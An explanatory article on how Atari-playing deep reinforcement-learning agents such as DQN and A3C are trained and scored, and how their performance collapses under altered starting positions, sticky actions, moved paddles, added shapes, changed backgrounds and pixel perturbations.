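# How Atari-Playing Deep Reinforcement-Learning Agents Fail under Altered Games and Adversarial Pixel Changes

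## What an Atari agent sees, learns and is tested on

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network controls something, such as a paddle in a video game, and receives a numerical reward when it does well. Training adjusts the network's weights to make actions that lead to reward more likely. The best-known early successes came on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. In 2013 the AI company DeepMind introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned seven of these games from the screen image and the score. A 2015 paper in *Nature* extended the test to 49 games and reported play comparable to that of a professional human games tester.

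Within a few years, other researchers were altering the games after training, or altering the images sent to the network, and agents with superhuman scores often lost much of the performance they had gained in training. How to interpret those losses depends on what the network receives as input, what it learns from, and how researchers score it.

Almost all of the research uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), an emulator that lets a program play Atari games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) presented it as a common interface to hundreds of games and a platform for evaluating "general, domain-independent agents".

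### One decision of a DQN agent

The Atari emulator produces 60 frames a second, each of 210×160 pixels in a palette of 128 colours. A fixed routine shrinks each frame before the network receives it. The routine in DeepMind's *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) converts the frame to grey-scale, reduces it to 110×84 pixels and crops it to an 84×84 square that roughly covers the playing area, leaving 7,056 brightness values. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) rescaled these values to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and researchers who attack the agents by changing pixels measure their changes on the same scale.

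Because the frames are converted to grey, a test that recolours an object can affect the agent only by making the object lighter or darker. A red paddle and a green paddle of equal brightness produce the same input.

The network receives the last four processed frames together because a single frame shows where the ball is but not where it is going. It can pick up movement from the differences between the frames, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains. The agent usually chooses an action once every four frames and holds it in between, which makes 15 decisions a second, so the four stacked frames cover about a fifth of a second of play. The full input is 84×84×4, or 28,224 numbers. The agent gets no rules, no list of objects, and no labels showing which pixels are a ball or a paddle.

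These numbers pass through a convolutional network, a type of neural network for images. Its first layer slides 32 filters across the picture in steps of four pixels. Each filter is an 8×8 grid of weights that produces a large number wherever the picture matches its pattern. A second layer applies 64 filters to the output of the first, and a third applies 64 to the output of the second. The third layer outputs 64 maps of 7×7 positions, which can be worked out from the network's code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

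Up to this point the network applies the same filters to every part of the screen. The next layer has 512 units, each with a separate weight for every position in every map. A paddle that sits a little higher than usual may therefore feed into weights that training adjusted for something else, or hardly adjusted at all. The network may still work when objects move, but this layer removes any guarantee that it will.

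The last layer outputs one number, called a Q-value, for each action the game allows. A Q-value is the network's prediction of the total future reward if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. Later rewards count for less. With the usual discount factor of 0.99 per decision, a point scored a hundred decisions from now (between six and seven seconds of play) counts for about 37% of a point scored immediately. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. DQN's policy is deterministic, meaning that the same four frames always lead to the same action.

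In DeepMind's 2015 analysis of a Pong rally, every action had a Q-value of around 0.7 while the ball was travelling towards the agent's side, since the agent still had time to recover from any of them. A moment later, when the paddle had to move up to meet the ball, the value of "up" stayed high and the value of "down" fell to −0.9, close to the −1 reward for losing a point.

Only the order of the Q-values determines what the agent does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), a study of DQN's tendency to overestimate action values, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver note that the agent would play no worse if every value were too high by the same amount. But a small error can change the agent's action if it gives the wrong action the highest value.

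### Where the Q-values come from

At the start of training the weights are random and so is the play. As the agent plays, it stores its experiences in a memory that holds the latest million of them, each made up of what the screen showed, what the agent did, what reward followed and what the screen showed next. Every few steps the training program draws 32 of these at random and nudges the weights so that the Q-value of the action taken moves towards a target:

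target = reward received + 0.99 × (highest Q-value in the next situation)

The network thus learns partly from its own later predictions. Most decisions in Pong bring no reward, so the value of a well-placed paddle has to spread backwards from the moment a point is scored, one decision at a time, over many updates. To keep the targets from shifting constantly, the program computes them with an older copy of the network, which it refreshes every 10,000 steps. The agent also acts at random, all the time at first and a tenth of the time later on, so that it keeps trying alternatives.

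Van Hasselt and his co-authors trained each network for 200 million frames, which is more than five weeks of continuous play at normal speed and took about a week on one graphics processor. Each network's experience comes from a single game, with one layout, one set of colours and one kind of opponent. The updates raise an action's Q-value when the current pattern of pixels has tended to precede reward. They do not distinguish a pattern that causes the reward from one that only accompanies it in that game, and nothing in the training reveals the difference while the game stays the same.

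The asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), which appears beside DQN in many of the later tests, takes the same kind of input. Its network ends in two parts that share all the earlier layers. One part gives a probability for each action, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities, so the same screen can lead to different moves. The other part estimates how much reward to expect from the present situation. Training raises an action's probability when it turns out better than that estimate and lowers it when it turns out worse. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, which replaces DQN's memory of past experience with many copies of the agent running at once, each in its own copy of the game. The variety among the copies stabilises training, as the memory does for DQN. After four days on 16 processor cores, A3C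 had beaten the best earlier average score over 57 games in half the training time. Like DQN, A3C trains on one game at a time.

### How researchers score the agents

Raw scores say little to anyone who does not know the game. A score of 20 is close to perfect in Pong and poor in Breakout. Researchers therefore place each agent on a scale where random button-pressing is 0% and a reference human is 100%. Google gave the formula in its own announcement of the *Nature* results, Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*:

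human-normalised score = 100 × (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

In Pong, random play scored −20.7 (it loses almost every point), the human tester 9.3 and DQN 18.9. DQN beat random play by 39.6 points and the human beat it by 30, so DQN's margin was 132% of the human's. The following figures come from the same tables by van Hasselt and colleagues.

| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | Human-normalised score |
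|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 132% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,708% |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 29.6 | 30.3 | 102% |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 20,181.8 | 5,286.0 | 26% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 15,693.4 | 2,311.0 | 13% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0 | 4,366.7 | 0.0 | 0% |

DQN's "human-level" scores vary widely across games. It outscored the tester on 23 of the 49 games in those tables. Its mean score over all 49 was 241%, but its median was 93.5%, and a few very large percentages account for most of the gap. Some of these are large because the tester scored barely better than random play. In Boxing, the tester scored 4.3 points and random play scored 0.1, so each point the agent scores adds about 24 percentage points.

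The scale also depends on which human players set the reference score and how the test is run. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found that methods for evaluating agents on the platform had become very diverse. Some tests last five minutes and others thirty. Some use "sticky actions", where the emulator occasionally repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one. Later work often replaces the professional tester's scores with those of expert players, which are much harder to match. Percentages from different papers are therefore not always comparable, and the safest comparison is between two scores that the same team obtained under the same conditions.

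In nearly all of these protocols, researchers tested the agent on the game it had trained on. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe the aim as a single algorithm that learns to play each game separately, and the 49 results in *Nature* likewise come from 49 separately trained networks. During training, researchers commonly test the agent at intervals on the game it is training on and keep the version that scored best. Elsewhere in machine learning, researchers ordinarily hold back some data from training and judge the system on that.

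### What "generalise" was supposed to mean

The 2015 paper opens by saying that a learning agent in situations of real-world complexity must extract efficient representations from rich sensory input and "use these to generalize past experience to new situations". In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) quote that sentence and object that researchers have rarely checked whether agents do so, because training and testing in identical environments hides any dependence on superficial cues.

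The DQN team's phrase "new situations" can be read modestly. A game of Space Invaders can produce screens that never came up in training, and playing well on them is a kind of generalisation. The team had some evidence for this, since the network's last hidden layer represented situations from human play and from the agent's own play similarly. But those situations all came from the unaltered game. The 49 scores could not show whether an agent could still play after someone moved its paddle or changed its opponent.

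Delfosse and colleagues separate the goal of an algorithm that can learn many different tasks from the goal of a trained agent that copes when its own task changes. The word "general" tends to blur the two. The Atari scores are good evidence that an algorithm can learn many tasks, but an algorithm that does this very well can still produce agents that do badly when their task changes.

Researchers usually examine the second with a zero-shot test. They train an agent on the original game, stop all learning, and then run the agent on a changed version that it has never practiced on. Delfosse and colleagues, for instance, ran each agent for 30 episodes per game and compared its scores on the original and the variation. They also measured random play on both versions, which is necessary because a change can make a game easier or harder even for a player who presses buttons at random.

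Researchers change the test in two ways, and the results mean different things. The first is to alter the game itself. Atari's source code is not public, so Delfosse and colleagues overwrite values in the console's memory while the game runs, for example to recolour an object or stop the cars in a traffic game. A person watching the screen would also notice the stationary cars, and the agent's next actions take place in the altered game.

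The second way leaves the game alone and alters only the pixels that the agent receives. Huang and colleagues changed the picture after it left the emulator and before it reached the policy. The attacker computes this change, called an adversarial perturbation, to make the agent act badly, rather than adding random noise. A common method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes little computation. The attacker keeps the change to every pixel within a fixed budget, written ε. When the budget is small enough, a person cannot tell the altered picture from the original.

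The difference affects how much of a failure can be blamed on the agent. A pixel perturbation does not change the task, so the best action stays the same, and if the agent now misses the ball, the network is at fault. A changed game may require different play, and a lower score on it can mean that the agent failed to adapt or that the game became harder. Distinguishing the two requires a comparison with people or with agents trained on the new version.

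## Unfamiliar starting positions and memorised action sequences

The mildest tests of a trained agent change neither the game nor the pixels. Researchers start the agent from a position it did not reach by itself, or slightly delay the effect of its button presses, and measure how much of its score it keeps. They began these tests because an Atari game played by a program plays out identically whenever the same actions are repeated.

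### Why a fixed sequence of moves can score well

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) explains that programmers commonly made up for this by drawing from a number generator once per frame, including during the title screen. A person takes a slightly different time to start playing each time, so the generator has reached a different number and the game unfolds differently, but a program that always starts on the same frame always gets the same game. Machado and colleagues note that almost every game in the ALE begins in the same state, and that the same actions always lead to the same outcome. Repeating the joystick moves from one good game could therefore produce the same score without any need to see the screen.

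An algorithm called the Brute, which some of the same researchers had developed, deliberately memorises action sequences. It keeps a tree of the games it has played, in which each branching point stands for one exact history of actions and screens. Because the same actions always have the same result, the algorithm needs to try an action only once at a branching point to learn where it leads. It works backwards from the ends of the branches to value each choice, then follows the best sequence found so far, with an occasional random action to look for a better one. The stored history includes the screens, but the algorithm never has to interpret them, because the actions taken so far already determine what they show.

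After 50 million frames, the Brute averaged 6,909 points in Asterix against DQN's 3,501, and 1,432 in Space Invaders against 673. It scored lower than DQN in the three other games that Machado and colleagues tried, including Freeway, where it got almost no points. In an earlier comparison under a different protocol, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. *Frog Soup* (2025) describes a similar search of Frogger that copied the game at every frame and tried each of the five possible moves.

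If the same screens always arrive in the same order, a DQN network that has linked each familiar screen to a good action will behave much as if it were following a list of moves, even though it has no such list and no counter tracking how far into the game it is. A high score on the unaltered game therefore has several possible explanations. The agent may in effect be replaying a sequence. It may respond sensibly to the screen, but only in situations close to its usual path through the game. It may also respond sensibly almost everywhere but depend on each action taking effect at exactly the moment it did in training.

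### No-op starts and human starts

DeepMind's 2015 test program pressed nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, before the agent took over (these empty actions are "no-ops"). This makes a single memorised list of actions less reliable, but the protection is weak because there are at most 31 different openings, and after each the game is as predictable as before. Machado and colleagues point out that methods like the Brute still do well under no-op starts, and that the no-ops have no effect in Freeway.

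Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a harsher test, which van Hasselt and colleagues then adopted. For each game they took 100 starting points from a human expert's play, started the agent from each one, and counted only the points it scored from there on. Gorila is Nair and colleagues' version of DQN that trains on many machines at once, and Double DQN is van Hasselt and colleagues' correction for DQN's overestimated Q-values. The median human-normalised scores over 49 games were as follows.

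| Agent | No-op starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 93.5% | 47.5% |
| Gorila | 96% | 78% |
| Double DQN | 114.7% | 88.4% |

DQN's median score fell by half, but memorisation does not explain the whole fall. Van Hasselt and colleagues' no-op test lasted five minutes of play, while their human-start test lasted up to thirty. Some starting positions also limit the score. For example, an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong cannot score 21 points from there, however well it plays. Comparing agents is more informative, since Gorila and Double DQN faced the same change of test and lost only about a fifth of their median scores. Van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that Double DQN's solutions do not exploit the determinism of the games.

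The no-op protocol gives a further reason to doubt that DQN was simply replaying a memorised sequence of actions. It made the agent act at random 5% of the time, or about 225 times in five minutes, and a fixed sequence would fail under that much disruption. If DQN had memorised something, it was more likely a set of responses to familiar screens.

### Random interference during play

Hausknecht and Stone tested how much randomness it takes to disrupt an agent that has memorised action sequences. They used two agents whose networks came from simulated evolution rather than DQN's kind of training. One had evolved on fully deterministic games and was known to memorise. The other had evolved with a random action inserted 0.5% of the time, which lowered its scores but made it more tolerant of randomness. They ran both agents on 61 games with three kinds of disturbance.

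Starting with up to 499 no-ops changed the memoriser's score in every game but Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. The no-ops also considerably hurt the tolerant agent, so a low score after a random start did not reliably identify the memoriser. Random actions during play distinguished the two agents better, and a rate of 0.5% was enough to hurt the memoriser. Occasionally repeating the agent's last action for an extra frame separated them most clearly, because it hurt the memoriser just as much and had very little effect on the tolerant agent.

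Machado and colleagues turned that idea into the standard for sticky actions, with a 0.25 probability at every frame that the previous action is repeated. If the agent switches from left to right, the switch takes effect at once 75% of the time, one frame late about 19% of the time, and later in the remaining 6%. A player who watches the screen can usually correct for such a short delay, but one replaying a memorised list of actions cannot. The chance that twenty changes of direction in a row all take effect on time is about 0.3%.

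They then repeated the comparison between the Brute and DQN with sticky actions switched on. The random-play scores are only a rough guide because they come from van Hasselt and colleagues' tables, which used a different protocol.

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 | 210 |
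| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 | 364 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 0.0 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 | 68 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 | 148 |

With sticky actions, the Brute's score dropped to about the level of random button-pressing, while DQN's hardly changed. This is good evidence that DQN does not need a deterministic game to learn. It is weaker evidence about the DQN agents of 2015, because the DQN tested with sticky actions had also trained with them. An agent trained on the deterministic game might do worse when tested with sticky actions, but this experiment did not test that.

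Sticky actions have since become common, though not universal. Google's research software *Dopamine* (2018) uses them by default. They typically lower scores in Dopamine, but DQN's successor Rainbow still outscores DQN. *First return, then explore* (2020) observed that many recent papers still used no-op starts, while *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) follows Machado and colleagues' settings. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents trained with sticky actions still fail on simplified games.

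### Situations off the agent's usual path

Sticky actions push an agent slightly off its usual path. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied larger departures in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used Amidar, a game in which the player walks along the lines of a grid, scores the first time it crosses each line segment, and dies on touching any of five enemies. They wrote their own editable copy of the game and trained an improved form of DQN on it.

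The researchers sorted game states by whether the agent could reach them. "On-policy" states are those the agent reaches through its own play. "Off-policy" states are possible in the game, but the agent does not reach them through its own play. To produce them, the researchers let a human or a differently trained agent play the opening, or made the agent take 10 or 20 random actions in mid-game. "Unreachable" states cannot arise in the ordinary game, though a person would see little difference. To create these, the researchers removed some enemies, shifted one enemy along its track, added a line segment, filled in one to four segments before the start, or moved the player's starting point.

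The agent did worst when segments were already filled in or the player started in a different position. It mostly stood still, and often died without crossing a single segment. In one example, filling in a single segment cut the reward by about 90%, although the agent was, if anything, closer to finishing the level. The Q-values did not predict these failures, because the network consistently overestimated how well it would do in off-policy and unreachable states, though its estimates for the normal game were about right.

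The filled segment is the most informative case. In this copy of Amidar the enemies follow a fixed timetable, so an agent replaying memorised moves would have walked its usual route and lost only the points for that segment. The agent that froze was responding to the screen, but it responded badly to one it had not seen. This suggests that its policy is reliable only near its usual path. A test with sticky actions alone would not distinguish such a policy from one that is reliable everywhere.

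Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each alteration to check whether the altered games were simply harder. These agents earned 90% of the normal reward with a moved starting point and 77% with filled segments, so good play was possible in both cases. The agent trained with enemies removed earned only 14%, which is odd for what looks like an easier game and makes that comparison hard to use. All of these results come from a re-implementation of one game.

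More varied training helped most. An agent that began every training game with 50 random actions earned nearly twice the baseline's reward from human starts and in all the unreachable conditions. Halving the size of the fully connected layers, where each screen position has its own weights, helped somewhat. Training until the score stopped rising led to slightly worse generalisation than stopping early.

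Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, found the same weakness outside Atari, in simulated robots that learn to walk or hop. They had one trained agent start a run and another take over partway through. They took the handover positions only from the first agent's best runs, so a competent agent could continue from every one. Human starts in Atari do not guarantee this. With a humanoid robot, agents trained with a common algorithm called PPO failed 3.9% of the time in ordinary tests and 81.6% of the time when they took over from other PPO agents. Failure rates were 10% or less with a four-legged robot, which is much harder to tip over.

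Videos of the robots suggested that takeovers failed because each agent balanced with the upper body in its own particular posture and had never practised the change of posture that a takeover required. Lan and colleagues then let agents restart some of their training runs from the moments in their own history where the predicted reward was lowest. This cut the failure rate from 38.0% to 5.8% when one SAC-trained agent took over the humanoid from another, with no loss in ordinary performance. As in Amidar, varied starting positions accounted for much of the improvement.

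A system overfits when it does well on its training material and badly on anything else. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) reports that standard reinforcement-learning agents "could overfit in various ways". Overfitting can persist even when the training material is varied. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents trained on 20,000 randomly generated mazes still did noticeably worse on new ones. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that agents trained on a single level of a Zelda game came close to the maximum score there but often did worse than random play on other levels. An Atari agent, which trains on one game with one opening, is much closer to the single-level case than to the 20,000 mazes.

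### The same game on a second robot

An agent can also fail when the game, the screen and the starting position are all familiar. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, built a robot that moves a real Atari joystick while a camera films the game on a small display. The joystick responds roughly 165 milliseconds, or about ten frames, after the display changes, not counting the time the network needs to choose an action. The agent trained on this robot for six hours per game. The researchers then tested each saved policy on the same robot and on a second robot of identical design with its own joystick.

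The policies did worse on the second robot in all six games, and their performance dropped most in games that need precise timing. In Pong, the paddle moved towards the ball but consistently missed it by a small margin.

Replaying a memorised sequence is unlikely to explain the original scores here, because a camera and motors never produce quite the same game twice. The Pong agent also went to roughly the right place, whereas the Amidar agent seemed lost. This suggests that the Pong agent's policy had fitted itself to the small delays and movements of one particular machine. The robot and the joystick changed together, so the experiment does not show which of them caused the misses, or whether the presses came at the wrong time or the stick travelled slightly differently. Performance improved in the two games where the researchers let the agent continue learning on the second robot.

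## Moved paddles, added walls and changed colours

The second robot in *Physical Atari* played an unaltered game. Other researchers changed the game or its appearance, and several chose Breakout. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into rows of bricks near the top. Each brick the ball hits disappears and scores points, and the player loses the ball if it gets past the paddle. An agent that had learned to return the ball with the paddle should have little trouble with a paddle that sits slightly higher.

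### Five variations of Breakout

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, tested A3C on changes of this kind. They worked at Vicarious AI, a company in California, and used their own version of Breakout with five variations:

- Offset paddle: the paddle sits a few pixels higher.
- Middle wall: a wall in the middle of the screen blocks the ball, so the agent has to aim around it to reach the bricks.
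- Random target: a group of bricks disappears when the ball hits any of them and reappears at a random place, so the agent has to keep aiming afresh.
- Juggling: there are no bricks, and the agent has to keep three balls in play.
- Half negative bricks: the bricks on one side earn a point each and those on the other side cost a point.

The ball and paddle move in much the same way in every version, but the best way to play changes more in some than in others. With the offset paddle, the agent only has to meet the ball a moment sooner. In the juggling version, it has to work out which ball will reach the bottom first, which it never has to do with one ball.

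The researchers compared A3C with their own system, the Schema Network, which learns the rules of the game and uses them to plan its moves. Its input is a list of the small parts that make up the paddle, bricks, walls and ball, each with a position and a label. A rule, or schema, predicts what will be true at the next step if all its conditions hold now. For example, if part of the paddle is at some position and the action is "left", that part will be further left at the next step. Several schemas can predict the same result, and an object stays where it is if no schema predicts a change. The system learns schemas one at a time from recorded play. It searches for a set of conditions that never gives a false prediction in the data, removes the unnecessary conditions, and then turns to the events it cannot yet predict. To choose its actions, it runs the rules forward to find rewards that seem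 reachable, picks the soonest, and works backwards to the actions that would lead to it while avoiding as many losses as it can. Each schema applies anywhere on the screen, so a rule about the ball and the paddle does not depend on the paddle's height.

One A3C agent received only the colour image. The other also received 34 image layers marking the kind of object at each pixel and the position of each part of the paddle. Neither trained further on the variations. The scores below are averages per game, with the spread after the ±. This version of Breakout deducts points for a lost ball, so scores can be negative.

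| Variation | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | not given | not given | 36.33 ± 6.17 |
| Offset paddle | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 41.42 ± 6.29 |
| Middle wall | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 35.22 ± 12.23 |
| Random target | 6.83 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |
| Juggling | −39.35 ± 14.57 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |

The Schema Network scored about as well with the offset paddle and the middle wall as it did on the standard game. In juggling, where the best possible score is zero, it rarely dropped a ball. A3C scored far lower on all four variations. The object layers helped it with the offset paddle and in juggling, but made almost no difference with the random target and did not help with the middle wall.

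The half-negative-bricks test used separately trained agents. Six brick colours earned a point and two cost a point, and during training the negative bricks appeared in random positions. For the test, the researchers put all the positive bricks on one side and all the negative ones on the other. An agent that had learned that colour determines the reward should aim for the positive side. The Schema Network scored 5.77 ± 4.30, A3C with object layers 1.55 ± 6.41, and A3C with the image alone −3.80 ± 7.55. Kansky and colleagues report that A3C showed no preference for either side. The Schema Network scored 4.22 points more than the better A3C agent, but this difference is smaller than the spread of either agent's scores, so the result is weaker evidence than the offset-paddle result.

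### How much the Breakout result can bear

Critics of deep learning have often cited the offset-paddle result, but the experiment has several limitations. A3C trained on 200,000 frames, a thousandth of the 200 million that van Hasselt and colleagues used to train each DQN network. The table has no A3C score for the standard game, so readers cannot calculate what share of its score A3C lost when the paddle moved. Vicarious, the company behind the work, wrote in its own account that the same agent had reached expert scores on the original game. A3C is therefore unlikely to have failed to learn Breakout, but the account does not give its score on the standard game.

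The A3C figures also average only the best two of five training runs, because A3C did not learn reliably, while the Schema Network figures average all five. This choice favours A3C, so it cannot explain A3C's low scores. A3C's scores varied widely, in one case with a spread of 20 points around an average of 0.60. Kansky and colleagues state that the Schema Network beat the better A3C agent by more than one standard deviation on every variation in the table. This is only just true in juggling, where the gap is 17.41 points and the standard deviation is 17.39.

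The Schema Network also had a large advantage in the comparison. It received a list of correctly labelled objects, whereas an ordinary Atari agent has to find the objects in the pixels. Kansky and colleagues assume that a vision system will do this. They also acknowledge that their games are deterministic and that the objects' positions are known with certainty. The results therefore show that rules about objects transfer well once the objects have been identified, but not that a system could learn both to identify the objects and to infer the rules from the screen.

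The Schema Network's scores help to show whether the altered games were simply harder. It scored slightly higher with the offset paddle than on the standard game, so good play was clearly possible with that change. The random target may well make the game harder, since the Schema Network lost over 40% of its standard score there. It had trained for 100,000 frames on a smaller version of Breakout, so even the standard game's layout was new to it.

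The experiment is good evidence that a briefly trained A3C agent's play does not transfer when the paddle is raised, but much weaker evidence of how far a fully trained Atari agent's performance would drop.

### Why a network need not transfer to a new paddle height

A3C probably struggles with the offset paddle because its fully connected layer has separate weights for each screen position. In the convolutional layers before it, the pattern an object produces moves with the object. DQN's three convolutional layers move their filters in steps of 4, 2 and 1, so one step in the final 7×7 maps equals 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 pixels of the 84×84 picture. Moving the paddle up by eight pixels therefore produces the same pattern one row higher, apart from effects at the edge of the screen. A move of two or three pixels falls between steps, so it also changes the values in the pattern.

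The fully connected layer receives the 64 maps as a single list of 64 × 7 × 7 = 3,136 numbers. Each of its units computes

output = max(0, b + sum of w(m, r, c) × a(m, r, c))

where a(m, r, c) is the value in map m at row r and column c, w(m, r, c) is the weight for that value, and b is a constant. During training, each weight changes roughly in proportion to

(error signal for the unit) × a(m, r, c)

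If a feature never appears in a particular row during training, a(m, r, c) is zero there in every frame, so the weight keeps its random starting value.

Breakout's paddle moves only sideways, so training adjusts the weights for paddle-like patterns in every column, but only near the bottom of the screen. The ball travels almost everywhere, so training adjusts the weights for ball-like patterns over most of the screen. If the game is altered to place the paddle higher, a unit that used to respond when the ball was to the left of the paddle may respond to something else or not at all, even though the filters still detect both objects.

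This would also explain why the object layers helped A3C only a little with the offset paddle. They label the paddle correctly at its new height, but the network that processes the labels, unlike a schema, has later weights that are specific to positions and must be relearned.

Transfer is still possible under this explanation. Each value in the final maps depends on a patch of 36×36 pixels, so a paddle that moves slightly stays inside the same patches, and a network trained with paddles at many heights could learn to handle all of them. Witty and colleagues found that smaller fully connected layers generalised somewhat better in Amidar, which fits the explanation. Kansky and colleagues did not test it directly, as they could have done by, for example, giving A3C a network without position-specific weights.

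### Adding shapes that leave the game unchanged

Raising the paddle changes the task slightly, because the agent must meet the ball sooner. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) changed only what appears on the screen. They used Atari's Breakout and trained A3C for much longer than Kansky and colleagues had. Their agent passed 300 points after 43 million frames.

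They then made four new versions of the game. The first had a brick-sized rectangle at a fixed place in the background. The second had a square that moved to one of three places every 1,000 steps. The third had green lines across the background, and the fourth had diagonal lines on the left side. None of these shapes affected the ball. The agent, which had scored 302 points on the original game, played each version with no further training.

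| Added to the screen | Score without help | Score with translated images |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rectangle | 3 | 362 |
| Moving square | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonal lines | 0 | 338 |

Without help, the agent did about as well as random button presses, which score 1.7 in van Hasselt and colleagues' tables. A person would probably ignore the rectangle after a moment. This failure is much clearer than the one with the offset paddle, because the standard-game score is known, the agent had trained for a long time, and the best way to play had not changed.

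Gamrian and Goldberg next tested whether the trained agent at least had a head start in learning the altered game. They tried four versions of the usual method, fine-tuning, which continues training from the existing weights instead of starting from random ones. The first kept training all the old weights. The second did the same but reset the output layers to random weights. The third and fourth froze the three convolutional layers and retrained the rest, the third from the old weights and the fourth from random ones. Gamrian and Goldberg trained every agent for 60 million frames and averaged three runs of each.

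None of the four forms of fine-tuning beat training from scratch. The best took just as long, and others were slower. With the fixed rectangle, agents trained from scratch reliably passed 300 points, while agents that started from a trained network struggled to pass 200 and varied greatly from run to run. The success of the agents trained from scratch also shows that the altered versions were not harder to learn than the original game.

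Gamrian and Goldberg attribute the slow relearning to overfitting on details of the original images. Reduced exploration may also contribute. They noticed that their agents learned to score with as few actions as possible, and an agent that has settled on a few actions may explore an unfamiliar game less than an untrained agent does. Their experiments do not separate the two explanations.

### Translating the new image into the old one

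The column of translated scores comes from a remedy that does not change the agent's weights. Gamrian and Goldberg trained a second network to turn each image of the altered game into an image of ordinary Breakout, and the agent chose its action from the translated image.

They had no matching pairs of images from the two games, so they used a method that needs only two unmatched collections, which they gathered by letting untrained agents play. One generator turns altered images into original-looking ones, and another does the reverse. For each kind of image, another network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushes the generators towards realistic output. Translating an image one way and then back must also return something close to the starting image. This discourages a generator from producing a realistic Breakout screen unrelated to the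 ball's current position.

The translations had obvious faults, such as a missing ball or smudged or missing bricks, but the agent still scored at least 300 on all four versions. The method used 100,000 images of each altered game, whereas training a new agent took tens of millions of frames. The agent scored 3 points with the rectangle on the screen and 362, with the same weights, once the translator had removed it. It could therefore still play the game, and had failed because it did not respond properly to an image with an extra shape in it.

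The translated scores look somewhat better than they should, partly because the researchers chose among successive versions of the translator by the agent's test-game score. The reported figures are therefore closer to a best result than to a typical one. The choice of translation method also mattered a great deal. In a separate comparison on the fixed-rectangle version, the agent scored 399 points with UNIT, the researchers' preferred method, and 26 with CycleGAN. Because the translator needs a collection of images from the altered game, it cannot help an agent the first time the agent encounters a change.

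Image translation worked less well in Road Fighter, a Nintendo car-racing game whose four levels differ in scenery, road width and difficulty. An agent that scored over 10,000 points on the first level scored 0 on each of the others. Translation raised these scores to 5,350, 5,350 and 2,050. One remaining problem was that the translator coloured bonus cars, worth 1,000 points each, red like ordinary cars, so the agent steered around them. For each level, Gamrian and Goldberg then trained a new agent to imitate five recorded games played by the agent that used translation, before training it normally. The new agents passed 10,000 points on all three levels, using between about an eighth and two fifths of the frames needed to train from scratch.

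### Backgrounds that change during training

The Breakout agents had trained only against a plain black background. Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, give some reason to doubt that a more varied background would have been enough to prevent the agents' collapse. They took 16 Atari games, mostly ones with black backgrounds, and replaced every black pixel with the matching pixel from a video of driving cars. The video played during the game, so the background changed naturally from frame to frame.

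Their agents trained on the altered games from the start, so unlike the tests above, this experiment measures whether an agent can learn to separate the game from an irrelevant moving picture. It does not measure how well agents cope with new videos, because the researchers drew the training and testing videos from the same set of 840.

They trained four algorithms: DQN, PPO, A2C (a version of A3C whose copies of the agent update together) and ACKTR, a relative of A2C that computes its updates differently. With the video background, the agents failed completely in some games and lost only a little in others. To check whether any unpredictable background would have the same effect, they also ran four games with random noise in place of the video. Scores were highest with the black background, lower with noise and lowest with the video. In Amidar, ACKTR and PPO did almost as well with noise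 as with black, but far worse with the video. In Beam Rider, none of the algorithms learned to play well with either noise or video.

The difference between noise and video suggests that structure in the background, such as edges and movement that resemble game objects, hurts the agents more than unpredictability does. Unlike anything in random noise, a moving car keeps its shape from one frame to the next, and the network has to learn that it is not an enemy or a ball. Part of the loss may simply come from poor visibility, because a small bright ball may be very hard for a person or a network to see against a bright car once the frames are shrunk to 84×84 and turned grey. The experiment has no human scores to compare with. The researchers also report that their results matched published ones for only some games, and that two widely used code libraries gave very different scores, so the exact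 size of each drop is uncertain.

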